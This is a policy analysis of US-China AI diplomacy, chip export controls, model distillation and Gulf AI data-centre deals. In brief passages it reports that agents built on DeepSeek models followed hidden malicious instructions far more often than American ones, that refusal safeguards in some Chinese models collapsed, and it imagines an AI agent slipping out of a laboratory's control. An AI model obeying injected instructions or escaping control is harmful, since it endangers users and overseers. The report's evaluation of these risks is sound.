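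The Australian case exposes another gap, because the affected government, Australia's, isn't part of the channel. The United States would have to warn China about an American model in the Australian government's computers, while Australia would have to rely on its alliance with the United States or on OpenAI. In the hospital case, China would be responsible for reporting an incident that involved a Chinese model, but the Americans would know about it first, since the model's developer can't see what people do with downloaded copies. A workable rule would therefore let the victim's government ask questions as well as require the developer's government to give warnings.

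A hotline also helps only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence ministers and China refused. The equipment worked, but Chinese officials often treat talking as a favour they can withdraw when they are angry, while American officials want to talk most when relations are bad. The two countries agreed on a hotline for cybercrime in 2015, and it did little to settle their arguments about hacking.

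An AI channel would be more likely to work if technical staff on both sides could use it without asking their leaders each time. So far the talks have run through Bessent and He, who also negotiate tariffs. They are senior enough to get decisions made, and they meet often. But neither the US Treasury nor the vice-premier's office tests AI models or commands troops, and a trade dispute over soya beans, for example, could easily interrupt talks about runaway AI agents.

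The instructions for what happens after a message is sent may matter most. In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article summarised by EconoTimes, LaRoche argues that the two countries still lack a shared understanding of how to respond. A simple procedure might require the receiving government to confirm the message within an hour, name an engineer who can discuss it, and avoid retaliating while the two sides compare evidence. It might also require the sender to say whether it had stopped the model. Such a procedure would let an honest government make itself understood, though it would not stop a government from lying.

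Bessent blamed OpenAI's management for the Hugging Face break-in and said laboratories could slow down whenever they liked. He has a point about responsibility, but the channel depends on those managers reporting incidents to Washington quickly. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, thought the channel would be easy to set up but doubted that the two sides would use it well. They could easily test this by sending each other a fictional incident and timing the reply.

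### Larger summits and the United Nations

Governments have also tried to reach agreements in larger groups. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, about 60 countries and organisations, including China, India and France, endorsed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. The United States and Britain refused, for nearly opposite reasons. American officials objected to excessive regulation, while the British government said the statement lacked practical detail and did too little about national security.

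A year later, at a summit in New Delhi, 88 countries and organisations, including the United States, China and Britain, endorsed a voluntary declaration about spreading the benefits of AI. The declaration imposed no rules, so the United States could endorse it in the same week that the White House's technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the summit that his government would "totally reject global governance of AI".

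The United Nations has created two permanent bodies. In August 2025 the General Assembly set up a scientific panel of 40 experts, with no more than two from any country, to summarise evidence on AI's risks and benefits. It also set up a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, open to all UN members, with the first meetings set for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. Neither can make binding rules, and neither deals with military AI. When the Assembly voted on the panel's members in February 2026, 117 countries voted in favour, including China, Russia and most American allies. Only the United States and Paraguay voted against, and American diplomats argued that the panel exceeded the UN's proper role.

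In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed another institution, a World AI Cooperation Organization that would probably be based in Shanghai, and Xi promoted it again that November. Chinese officials present it as a way to give developing countries access to AI and a voice in its rules. It would also give China influence over the agenda and a forum for criticising American chip controls. China could sincerely hold both motives. The organisation would be more useful for AI security if it shared test results and incident reports than if it mainly helped Chinese companies find customers.

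Each country's preference suits its position. Beijing can expect sympathy from many developing countries at the UN, where each has one vote. Washington has more influence when it picks its partners or deals with China one-on-one. The Trump administration has also avoided accepting any international body's authority over American companies.

### Military AI and the Manchester Compact

The main international conferences on military AI have lost support as the subject has become more urgent. At the first, in The Hague in February 2023, about 60 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a call for responsible use. About as many endorsed a more detailed text in Seoul in September 2024, but China declined. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed, and the United States and China did not.

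The American position on autonomous weapons has changed too. In 2023 the United States launched a declaration on responsible military AI, which nearly 60 countries joined, though not China or Russia. It also voted for UN resolutions on autonomous weapons in 2023 and 2024. In November 2025 it voted against a similar resolution in a General Assembly committee, as did Russia, while 156 countries voted in favour. This record makes the Shenzhen pledge harder to interpret. The United States refused to sign general principles in February, then said it had agreed to a specific one in November, though only with China and without a published text.

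Britain has proposed the newest agreement. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on all countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the UK Prime Minister's Office says Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

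The G20 is a sensible place to try, since it includes the United States, China, Russia, India and Saudi Arabia, and is small enough for negotiation. An arrangement for disclosing incidents could also include countries such as Australia, which the US-China channel leaves out. But the group normally works by consensus, so any member could weaken the text. Independent checks will probably be the hardest part, because outsiders would have to be allowed to examine American and Chinese laboratories. If Burnham settles for a sentence about human control, he could probably get Xi's signature and perhaps Trump's, but the compact would add little to what the two leaders have already said.

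### Did political values predict who signed?

The table compares three countries' positions on nine texts or votes. The paired UN resolutions count as one, and the nine also include the Council of Europe's treaty on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024.

| Text or vote | United States | China | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military AI, The Hague, 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
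| Paired UN resolutions, 2024 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Council of Europe treaty, 2024 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Military AI, Seoul, 2024 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Paris statement, 2025 | No | Yes | No |
| Military AI, A Coruña, 2026 | No | No | Yes |
| UN panel members, 2026 | No | Yes | Yes |
| New Delhi declaration, 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Across the nine texts, the United States took the same position as Britain seven times and as China five times, so shared values may have had some effect. But the change of president in January 2025 explains the American record much better. The United States supported all five texts under Biden but only one of four under Trump, when it agreed with China as often as with Britain. Nine cases are too few to prove much, and counting them equally gives a vague declaration the same weight as a treaty.

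Values also don't explain well the contrast that Euronews reported in Shenzhen, where Xi called for restraint. Xi's words were closer to Burnham's than Trump's were. This doesn't show that China is more cautious in practice, since it has mostly endorsed texts that require little of it and has refused to endorse the last two on military AI. A country that is behind in AI also gives up less by calling for restraint.

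Countries divide most clearly by values over the Council of Europe treaty, which requires its members to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when they use AI. It is the only binding text in the table, but it excludes national defence and lets members exempt their national security work, so even the democracies that signed it have made no binding promises to each other about the most dangerous uses of AI.

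## Can a state restrict a rival's chips and still cooperate with it?

The United States tightened its controls on AI chips several times while negotiating with China about AI, and its newest rule took effect on the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. It similarly kept its embargo on technology exports to the Soviet Union throughout the years when the two countries signed the hotline, naval and missile agreements. Chips are harder to keep out of talks on AI, though, because the most dangerous models can't be trained without them.

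### How the controls work

American officials decide whether a chip needs a licence mainly from its total processing performance (TPP). This is the number of operations the chip can do each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H200 can do 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of about 15,800. It does half as many on 16-bit numbers, so the TPP is the same.

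A seller can apply for a licence to sell a chip above the limit, and the result depends on the review policy for that chip and customer. Under a "presumption of denial", officials refuse unless the applicant gives them a strong reason not to, while under "case-by-case review" they weigh each application.

These controls would achieve little if they covered only goods made in America, because TSMC makes most of Nvidia's chips in Taiwan. The foreign direct product rule extends them abroad. A foreign factory that makes chips with certain American software or machines needs an American licence to ship sufficiently powerful ones to a restricted country or customer. Nearly every advanced plant uses American machines, so few advanced chips fall outside the rule. Washington can punish a foreign company that breaks the rule by cutting off its access to American machines, software and parts.

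### From the first controls to the H200

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced the first broad controls on chip exports to China on 7 October 2022. They covered chips that had a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia soon sold China versions of its best chips with slower connections, including the H800, and DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. A year later, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the test of connection speed. It also limited performance relative to a chip's size, so that companies couldn't get round the rule by joining many small chips together.

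Nvidia then designed the H20, with a TPP of 2,368, just below one of the new limits of 2,400. The H20 was poor for training models but good for running finished ones, which depends heavily on how fast a chip can read its memory. The H20 could read its memory faster than the H100 could.

Officials also tried to stop China from getting chips made abroad. In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024) brought more foreign-made chipmaking machines under American law. The following month, the bureau's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) required foundries to presume that an advanced processor was a restricted AI chip unless they had specific grounds not to. By then, TSMC had already made the processors that reached Huawei through Sophgo.

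The Trump administration stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025, and Nvidia lost $4.5 billion on inventory and orders. The administration reversed the decision in July, during the dispute over rare earths. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick argued that Chinese developers would get "addicted" to American technology if they could buy Nvidia's weaker chips. In August, Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from the sales.

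On 8 December 2025 Trump went much further and allowed sales of the H200, with a 25% fee for the government, according to Pillsbury. An H200 has nearly seven times the TPP of an H20. The rule that followed in January 2026 moved chips to case-by-case review if their TPP was below 21,000 and their memory bandwidth was below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Officials were now measuring memory bandwidth, which had made the H20 so useful. Chinese companies' operations outside China still faced a presumption of denial, according to the Federal Register. Alibaba therefore had a better chance of getting a licence for H200s in Hangzhou than for the same chips in Malaysia.

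### The rule of November 2026

A simpler option for Chinese companies was to rent chips in Malaysia. Export law covers the movement of goods, software and technology, and a customer who logs in to someone else's data centre doesn't move the chips.

The new rule restricts remote access by controlling the chips' intended use. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a seller to get a licence if it has "knowledge" that chips are going to data centres, "wherever located, that will provide direct or indirect access" to a large amount of compute for certain customers. These customers are entities that are headquartered, or have an ultimate parent company headquartered, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. Officials will review applications case by case, so the rule restricts renting but doesn't ban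 it.

The law firm Morrison Foerster's guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), puts the limit at 12 million TPP for one data centre, or for several linked to work as one. About 760 H200s, or about 330 of Nvidia's newer B200s, would reach it. The 36,000 B200s that ByteDance was reportedly deploying in Malaysia would total more than 100 times the limit.

The limit still leaves some room for training. Training DeepSeek's V3 took about 2.8 million chip-hours, or two months on its 2,048 chips. On 760 similar chips, it would have taken about five months. The best models now take much more computing than V3, which dates from December 2024, so a developer that stayed under the limit would fall behind but could still do serious work. It might also rent chips from several data centres that aren't linked.

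Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Those that take on such customers later will also need a licence, even though the chips have already arrived. Online shops and social media companies can still rent chips to choose what their users see. Morrison Foerster calls some of the government's claims about the legality of past arrangements "contestable", so data-centre owners may well challenge them.

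For the five countries with a high risk of diversion, the rule exempts companies headquartered in the United States if the sellers report the shipments. It also threatens import restrictions against countries that tolerate evasion. It formally abolishes the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a Biden rule that officials had never enforced and that would have required licences to export the parameters of some of the most advanced closed models.

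The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the new rule, but the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it, according to BIS's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Bessent, who runs the Treasury, also leads the American side of the AI talks with China.

### What the controls have done

China has far less compute than it would have had without the controls. *Red Lines* (Remler, 2026), a study for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research organisation, cites an estimate that the United States would have more than ten times China's compute if it exported no advanced chips. Chinese developers also complain of shortages. Tang Jie, a co-founder of the Chinese developer Zhipu, said in early 2026 that the gap with American AI might be widening, and his company said it was stretching every chip just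 to serve its users. Zhipu was raising money at the time, so it had some reason to stress its need for chips, but Alibaba and DeepSeek have said similar things.

Smuggling has made up some of the shortage. In 2025 Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, also writing for CNAS, estimated that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle figure of 140,000. If they were as powerful as H100s, 140,000 chips would have about as much computing power as the roughly one million H20s that analysts estimate Nvidia legally sold in China that year.

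Prosecutors have found far fewer smuggled chips than the estimates suggest. On the day Trump announced the H200 sales, the Justice Department revealed a case involving $160 million of smuggled H100s and H200s, which would be about 5,000 chips at $30,000 each. Either most smuggling goes undetected or the estimates are too high. The first seems more likely, because smugglers hide their sales and the United States has few export officers abroad.

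Chip restrictions have affected Chinese models less than Chinese compute. Remler estimates that Chinese models were 3 to 12 months behind the best American ones over the two years to mid-2026. If better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given level of performance every eight months, a country with a tenth of its rival's compute should be more than two years behind, other things being equal. Total compute is a crude guide to this gap, since companies use most of theirs to run experiments and serve customers. Chinese developers also rented chips abroad, read published American research and learned from the outputs of American models.

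### Controls or Chinese policy?

China would have built up its chip industry anyway. It created a national investment fund for chips in 2014 and set targets for self-sufficiency in 2015, years before Washington restricted AI chips. But Chinese companies still tried to buy EUV machines, B200s and South Korean HBM, and couldn't. American controls, and the Dutch ones that Washington pressed for, therefore explain most of those shortages, rather than China's push for self-sufficiency.

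Chinese policy explains more of the fall in Nvidia's sales after July 2025. Washington was allowing sales of the H20 again, but Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying it, and in November Reuters reported that officials had told state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips. The two policies also reinforced each other. Chinese companies had shown little interest in Huawei's chips while they could get better ones from Nvidia, and the controls brought Huawei the customers that Beijing had struggled to find for it. The controls have therefore probably slowed Chinese AI while speeding up the growth of Chinese chipmaking.

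The H200 is the hardest case to explain. *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026) reports that the United States had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy it by May 2026. AsiaOne reports that Bessent spoke in November of a "paucity of orders" and attributed it to China's efforts to build its own chips, though he thought those chips were "probably many years behind". He gave no sales figures.

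He may be right, but buyers had other reasons to hesitate. The H200 came with a 25% fee and checks on who used it, and after the sudden H20 ban buyers couldn't be sure supplies would continue. A company that could rent B200s in Malaysia also had less reason to buy an older chip for use at home. If renting was an important reason, Chinese orders for the H200 should rise once the new rule takes full effect in February 2027. If they stay low, Beijing's policy becomes the better explanation.

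### The dispute over distillation

Chip controls do little against distillation, in which a developer sends a stronger model many questions, records the answers, and trains its own model to answer the same way. That takes far less compute than finding good answers by trial and error.

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have all reported such copying, and Remler notes that the accusations named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. In February 2026, Anthropic said the three companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, most of them by MiniMax and only about 150,000 by DeepSeek. Even 150,000 well-chosen answers could make a real difference. A model's training data contains trillions of words, but one late stage of training for DeepSeek's R1 used only about 800,000 examples.

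Only Anthropic has the full records behind these figures. It competes with the companies it accused and supports strict chip controls, so it has an interest in the conclusion. The US government's own accusation in September 2026, which Beijing rejected, gives Anthropic's claims some support.

DeepSeek had answered an earlier version of the charge in material published with its R1 paper in *Nature* in September 2025. It said it hadn't deliberately trained on OpenAI's outputs, but that web pages it collected contained some of them. That is plausible, since a lot of text on the internet comes from ChatGPT, but it doesn't address Anthropic's later claim about fraudulent accounts. Another common reply is that American developers also took other people's work without asking. Anthropic, for example, agreed in 2025 to pay authors $1.5 billion over pirated books. This makes American indignation less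 persuasive, but it doesn't show that the accusations are false.

The main worry for AI security is that distillation can copy a model's abilities without its safeguards. A student model trained on another model's answers about chemistry and code won't learn to refuse dangerous requests unless its developer teaches it to.

### CNAS on the threat from Chinese AI

Remler, who led AI policy in a State Department technology office, thinks Chinese models already pose a serious threat to American security. He attributes some of the risks to the Chinese state's own use of the models and others to people outside it coming to depend on them. The Chinese army has bought systems based on Alibaba's and DeepSeek's models, and some units have begun to use them for intelligence work. Remler thinks they aren't ready to control weapons in battle.

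His evidence is strongest on weak safeguards. American government testers found that AI agents running on DeepSeek's models were 12 times as likely as agents running on American models to follow malicious instructions hidden in their tasks. Tencent's new Hunyuan models refused 6% of harmful biological questions, down from 98% for earlier versions, and the refusal rate of ByteDance's models fell from 96% to 7%. Refusals recovered after public tests exposed the problem, which suggests the developers could have prevented it.

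Remler overstates the case in places. He writes that Chinese developers have done nothing about biological risks, but about a page earlier he notes that Alibaba's Qwen3 and Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking refuse most harmful biological questions. The testers examined models from 2025, and he acknowledges that such findings go out of date quickly.

Remler's most useful point is that officials should ask what Chinese models can do rather than how far behind they are, because the American lead does not protect against a Chinese model that can run cyberattacks without human help. He recommends two steps that don't require China's consent. The Commerce Department would publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of each major Chinese release, and the State Department would meet allies every month to share information.

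He dismisses people who favour cooperation with Beijing on shared risks as "willfully ignorant" of how the Communist Party uses AI safety for its own power. Yet his figures on refusals are a reason for such cooperation. If Chinese safeguards fail because developers don't test new models properly, better testing would make Americans safer. The benefit would be limited, since anyone can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model, but many people would use the model unmodified.

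### Do chip controls help or hurt the talks?

Three views of the controls lead to different predictions about when talks should succeed. The record is short, but it offers a rough test.

| Period | American action | Talks on AI |
|---|---|---|
| October–November 2023 | Tightens chip controls | Leaders agree to hold talks a month later |
| May 2024 | Keeps controls in place | Geneva meeting achieves little |
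| November–December 2024 | Tightens controls two weeks after Lima | Lima statement on nuclear weapons |
| January–May 2026 | Allows H200 sales and clears buyers | Leaders discuss a new dialogue |
| September 2026 | Accuses six Chinese companies of distillation | Both agree on a dialogue and incident channel |
| November 2026 | Restricts renting of compute | Military pledge, by the American account |

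In CNBC's *U.S. can hold AI talks with China* (2026), Bessent credits the talks to America's lead, and Lawder reports that Bessent didn't expect any talks if China led. But the United States was also ahead in 2024, when the Geneva talks failed, and the 2026 talks went further even though Chinese models had narrowed the gap, so a bigger lead evidently doesn't produce better talks. Bessent's view does fit the events of spring 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos gave Americans an ability that Chinese institutions wanted and couldn't get. Nobody can test his claim about a Chinese lead, because China hasn't had one.

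Bessent also said he would put "U.S. values" into the rules for AI and then "roll those out to the world". If Chinese officials believe him, they have less reason to share anything, since they would be helping to write American rules.

Carnegie's Singer would keep chip controls out of safety talks, which he wants limited to extreme risks. He rejects any "chips for safety" bargain, in which Washington would ease its controls in return for Chinese safety commitments. He doesn't explain why at length, but there are good reasons to reject one. The United States can't take chips back if China breaks its promise, and it can't yet check most promises about how the chips are used. Offering chips for safety would also give Beijing a reason to withhold precautions it might otherwise take in its own interest. Singer thinks China increasingly wants such precautions, and he points out that the Shanghai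 AI Laboratory has tested models for extreme risks, with results that Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark said were similar to his own company's.

The failure in Geneva, where chip controls hindered work on safety, supports Singer. So does the September 2026 agreement on an incident channel, which the two governments reached without announcing any concession on chips. The evidence from May 2026 is less clear, because reports of the approved H200 buyers appeared during the Beijing summit. Bessent said he knew nothing about the approvals, which the Commerce Department handled.

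Singer's advice to keep the two subjects apart will be difficult to follow. Washington has already reversed chip restrictions to get rare earths, so a Chinese negotiator could reasonably suppose that chip restrictions are negotiable. Chinese officials who complain about chips in the AI talks will also be speaking to the Treasury, which now writes chip rules. It would be easier to separate the subjects if different officials handled them.

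China's government says the controls damage relations more generally. According to Xinhua, its foreign ministry called the November rule "long-arm jurisdiction", meaning that Washington applies its own law to business between China and other countries. The commerce ministry urged Washington to return to consultation and threatened countermeasures if it persisted (每经网, *商务部新闻发言人就美商务部发布限制远程获取先进半导体相关措施答记者问*, 2026).

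Neither statement mentioned the AI dialogue or threatened to leave it, and two days later Xi called for coordination on AI risks. Beijing has broken off security talks over other grievances, such as in July 2024, when it suspended nuclear arms control talks because of American weapons sales to Taiwan. But it has usually answered chip controls with economic measures, such as the ban on gallium exports in December 2024. This record gives little evidence that controls stop the two governments from talking.

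But attending a meeting takes little trust. The controls could do more harm to cooperation when a government has to reveal something embarrassing. Suppose a Chinese laboratory loses control of an AI agent running on chips it rented in Malaysia without the licence that the new rule requires. A prompt warning could protect computers in many countries. It would also reveal the unlicensed chips to American officials, and the data centre might lose its supply of new ones. The laboratory and the data centre would therefore have a strong reason to keep quiet. Owners of smuggled chips would have the same reason to stay off any international register.

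American aviation has dealt with a similar conflict since 1976. Pilots can report dangerous mistakes to NASA, which removes their names, and the aviation regulator generally can't use the reports to punish them, except in cases involving a crime or an accident. The United States could similarly promise not to use a warning sent through the incident channel as evidence of an export violation, though investigators could still pursue the case with evidence from elsewhere. Members of Congress who want tighter controls would probably object that this helps smugglers, and a few smugglers might escape punishment because of it. But without such a promise, the United States is less likely to hear about an accident involving AI running on chips that China wasn't supposed to have.

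## On what terms do democracies build AI with the Gulf monarchies?

The United States refuses to sell China its best AI chips but licenses them to the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, although neither country elects its ruler or allows political parties. In return it has asked for commitments such as removing Chinese equipment and paying for data centres in America, but officials have published only a few of the terms. In March 2026 Iranian drones hit American-owned data centres in the Gulf, a danger to the deals that no licence covers.

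### What each side brings

The Gulf monarchies have gas, money and empty land, and their rulers can approve a large site without the long permit process that slows American projects. The biggest site planned, a five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, would strain even the UAE's power supply. At full size it could use power equal to a quarter of the country's current demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026). That is nearly all the output of Barakah, the UAE's four-reactor nuclear plant.

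American companies bring the chips, the models and the engineers to run them, and American forces are supposed to provide protection, but it has been patchy. In October 2025 Trump signed an order that treats an attack on Qatar as a threat to the United States, and five months later Iran hit Qatar's main gas plant. Iran was retaliating for American and Israeli air strikes, and it targeted Gulf neighbours that host American troops, so the bases may have drawn some attacks as well as deterring others.

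### Three deals

Microsoft made the oldest of these deals in April 2024, when it invested $1.5 billion in G42, an Emirati AI company, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. G42 is controlled by Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the brother of its president. By November 2025 Microsoft had brought chips equal to 21,500 of Nvidia's older A100s into the UAE and had licences for the equivalent of 60,400 more. Together, these equal about 26,000 H100s by the US government's measure of performance.

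The Abu Dhabi campus is far larger. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes a one-gigawatt data centre as the start of a five-gigawatt campus, with G42 leading the consortium. Egan reports that the deal would let the UAE import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. A current chip needs about two kilowatts, including cooling, so imports on that scale would use the campus's full five gigawatts in about five years.

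The first phase, Stargate UAE, is a $30 billion project with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. *UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026) reports that by 8 December 2026, nineteen months after the announcement, G42's data-centre company had finished two buildings for the first 200 megawatts. Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* adds that the site was only then entering commissioning, when engineers test the power and cooling before the buildings start operating.

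Saudi Arabia's project is Humain, a company that its sovereign wealth fund launched in May 2025. Humain still plans to build more than six gigawatts of data centers and says the war hasn't delayed it, according to Al-Eqtisadiah's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026). The Saudi newspaper also reports that Humain wanted to raise an initial $2.5 billion from investors. At Stargate UAE's cost per gigawatt, six gigawatts would cost $180 billion, and the initial round would cover less than 2% of that.

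| Project | Planned capacity | Working capacity in early December 2026 | Chip licences announced by November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft in the UAE | 200 megawatts more by the end of 2026 | Data centres in use; total power unclear | Equivalent of 81,900 A100s, including those already there |
| UAE campus | 5 gigawatts | First 200 megawatts still in testing | Up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s for G42 |
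| Humain | More than 6 gigawatts | Unclear | Up to 35,000 GB300s |

The licences for G42 and Humain date from November 2025. Each permits the sale of enough chips for only about 70 megawatts of data centre capacity, and does not prove that the chips arrived. A month earlier, Bloomberg reported that the US government had also licensed several billion dollars' worth of Nvidia chips for American companies' projects in the UAE.

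### The conditions

The promise to remove Chinese equipment is known mainly from reports and company statements. *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, says the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China in return for American technology. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, said in December 2023 that G42 was phasing out Chinese hardware, and Humain's chief executive has said Humain won't buy from Huawei.

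The scope of "AI ties" is unclear. Emirati phone networks use Huawei equipment. Four months after the campus deal, G42 and an Abu Dhabi university released K2 Think, a model built on Alibaba's Qwen. A downloaded model gives Alibaba little control over the people who use it. Network equipment is a more serious worry, because its maker may be able to monitor or interrupt traffic.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in May 2025 that American companies would run the UAE campus's data centres and manage the cloud services. OpenAI and Oracle are to operate Stargate UAE, while G42 builds it. But the November licences let G42 and Humain buy chips themselves, so this arrangement doesn't cover every American chip in the Gulf.

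An American operator can see which accounts use its machines and shut them off, but the local landlord controls the doors, cables and power, and the operator's staff are subject to Emirati law. A government can also bypass an American company's management by working through one of its employees. In 2022 an American jury convicted a former Twitter employee of acting as a Saudi agent, after he had looked up private details of the Saudi government's critics.

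The published promise about who may rent the chips is general. The White House said the UAE would align its security rules with American ones and protect American technology from diversion. Reuters reported in May 2025 that a fifth of the 500,000 chips a year would go to G42 and the rest to American companies. American export rules now also restrict large-scale renting by Chinese-owned companies in any country. A Chinese customer could still conceal its identity by renting through a company registered in Dubai, a city traders have used to get restricted goods into Russia. Preventing this depends largely on how carefully the operator checks who owns its customers.

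The location of model weights (a model's parameters) is even less clear. Smith said in 2024 that Microsoft might eventually move weights to the UAE and would guard them in something like a vault within a vault. Microsoft has since said that it uses its chips there to offer models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Chips must load a model's weights to run it, so working copies are probably already in the country. Encryption protects the weights in storage and, on recent chips, partly protects them while the model is running.

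Microsoft could avoid most of this risk by keeping its most capable models in America and sending the answers by cable. A signal takes roughly a tenth of a second to travel from Abu Dhabi to Virginia and back, which hardly matters to someone waiting for a chatbot to write a page.

Audits are the condition that outsiders know least about. The Commerce Department said G42 and Humain had to meet "rigorous" security and reporting requirements, but it didn't publish them. Reports from a company are a weaker check than inspections of it. The U.S. and UAE governments helped negotiate Microsoft's 2024 agreement with G42, which neither company has published in full. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, said the agreement lets Microsoft seek financial penalties through arbitration in London. This leaves Microsoft to police its own business partner, when accusing G42 would put its investment at risk.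 Financial penalties also wouldn't recover a stolen model.

The UAE has made a public and unusually concrete promise of matching investment. According to the White House, it will build or finance American data centres at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE. The Straits Times reports that the money will go partly to Stargate's American sites. The Saudi commitments are looser, with Egan counting more than $80 billion of investment between the United States and Saudi Arabia, spread across separate company deals. Matching investment helps the United States keep its lead in compute, but it does not stop a Chinese company from renting a machine in Abu Dhabi.

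### Do the deals keep China out?

Egan, who supports the deals, argues that the Gulf states will build large data centres anyway and that Washington should want them to use American technology. Once they depend on Nvidia's software, they will find it hard to change supplier. China has little to offer instead. In July 2025 Bloomberg reported that Huawei had offered Gulf buyers only a few thousand of its older AI chips, and Huawei can't meet demand at home. For now, the deals keep out a competitor that could hardly have supplied the campus, though it may be able to in the 2030s.

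Egan wants limits too. She would keep the most advanced training in the United States and its closest allies and give other partners less powerful computing. Five gigawatts is hard to fit into that plan. Even the first 200 megawatts could power about 100,000 chips, each at least twice as powerful as an H100. Together they would equal almost a quarter of Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's 2026 output.

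Critics doubt that the UAE will limit its ties to China. In November 2023 the New York Times reported that American intelligence agencies had warned about G42's work with Chinese companies, including Huawei. G42 denied passing on American technology and later sold its Chinese investments. Chip theft is probably the smaller danger at the campus, because an American operator would notice missing racks. It would be harder to detect a tenant hiding its identity to use the chips remotely, or someone copying a model.

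### Power for rulers

The deals also give a few unelected rulers leverage. If OpenAI came to rely on Abu Dhabi, the emirate's rulers could threaten to delay power or permits to get their way in an unrelated dispute. That threat looks modest today but would grow with the campus. Stargate UAE would have one gigawatt of capacity, a tenth of what OpenAI and its partners planned in America.

The Trump family's business ties to Abu Dhabi could also make Washington reluctant to enforce its conditions. In 2025 MGX, an Abu Dhabi fund that Sheikh Tahnoun chairs, invested $2 billion in the Binance exchange using a digital currency from a Trump family company. The New York Times found no proof that the chip deal was a reward, and the White House denied any link. Even so, Sheikh Tahnoun is also G42's controlling owner, so an official who found a violation there would have to report it to a president whose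 family has done business with him.

People worry about surveillance partly because the same man oversees national security and controls the company that builds the data centres. Reuters reported in 2019 that former American intelligence officers had helped the UAE hack the phones of activists and journalists. Later that year the New York Times reported that American officials believed ToTok, a popular messaging app linked to G42, was an Emirati spying tool. ToTok denied it.

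The public conditions concern China and investment. They don't forbid the UAE from using American chips to watch its own residents, and an American operator may not notice if it does. In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some services to an Israeli military intelligence unit that had stored recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. The company acted after journalists exposed the project, and said it hadn't looked at the customer's data. An Emirati journalist would take a much greater risk by publishing such a story. A contract that lets an outside auditor check government accounts for prohibited uses would help somewhat, though Gulf rulers might well refuse it.

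### Data centres in a war

On 1 March 2026, at the start of the Iran war, drones damaged three data centres run by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. Two in the UAE were hit directly, and a drone landed near the third, in Bahrain, according to Fortune's *Iran's revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services* (2026). The resulting outages affected banking and payments (Kahn, *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, 2026). Uptime Institute, which studies data-centre failures, called the strikes the first confirmed military attack on one of the giant cloud companies.

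AWS divides each region into availability zones, each a group of data centres with its own power supply, so that a fire or power cut in one leaves the others running. The strikes knocked out two of the three zones in the UAE, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. If each zone failed one day in a hundred, independently of the others, two particular zones would fail together one day in ten thousand. That calculation doesn't apply when an enemy targets both zones, because the failures are no longer independent.

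Six months later AWS said it couldn't recover data that customers had kept only in one of the Emirati zones, and its Bahrain region was effectively offline. *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) also reports that most customers had resumed work elsewhere from backups or surviving copies. AI developers can likewise keep copies of a model's parameters on another continent, but chips are too scarce to keep a hundred thousand spares there.

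Iran's Revolutionary Guard said it attacked Amazon because the company supported the American military. In April Iran's armed forces released a video naming Stargate UAE as a possible target, with a map. The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran attacked during the war.

The UAE is revising its plans, according to The Straits Times. Four of Reuters' six unnamed sources said the campus would probably become a network of sites around the country. Officials were considering underground buildings, caverns in the northern mountains for military data, and defences against drones and missiles. The first phase would go ahead with some changes. G42 said work was progressing as planned, but that it kept the project's details under review.

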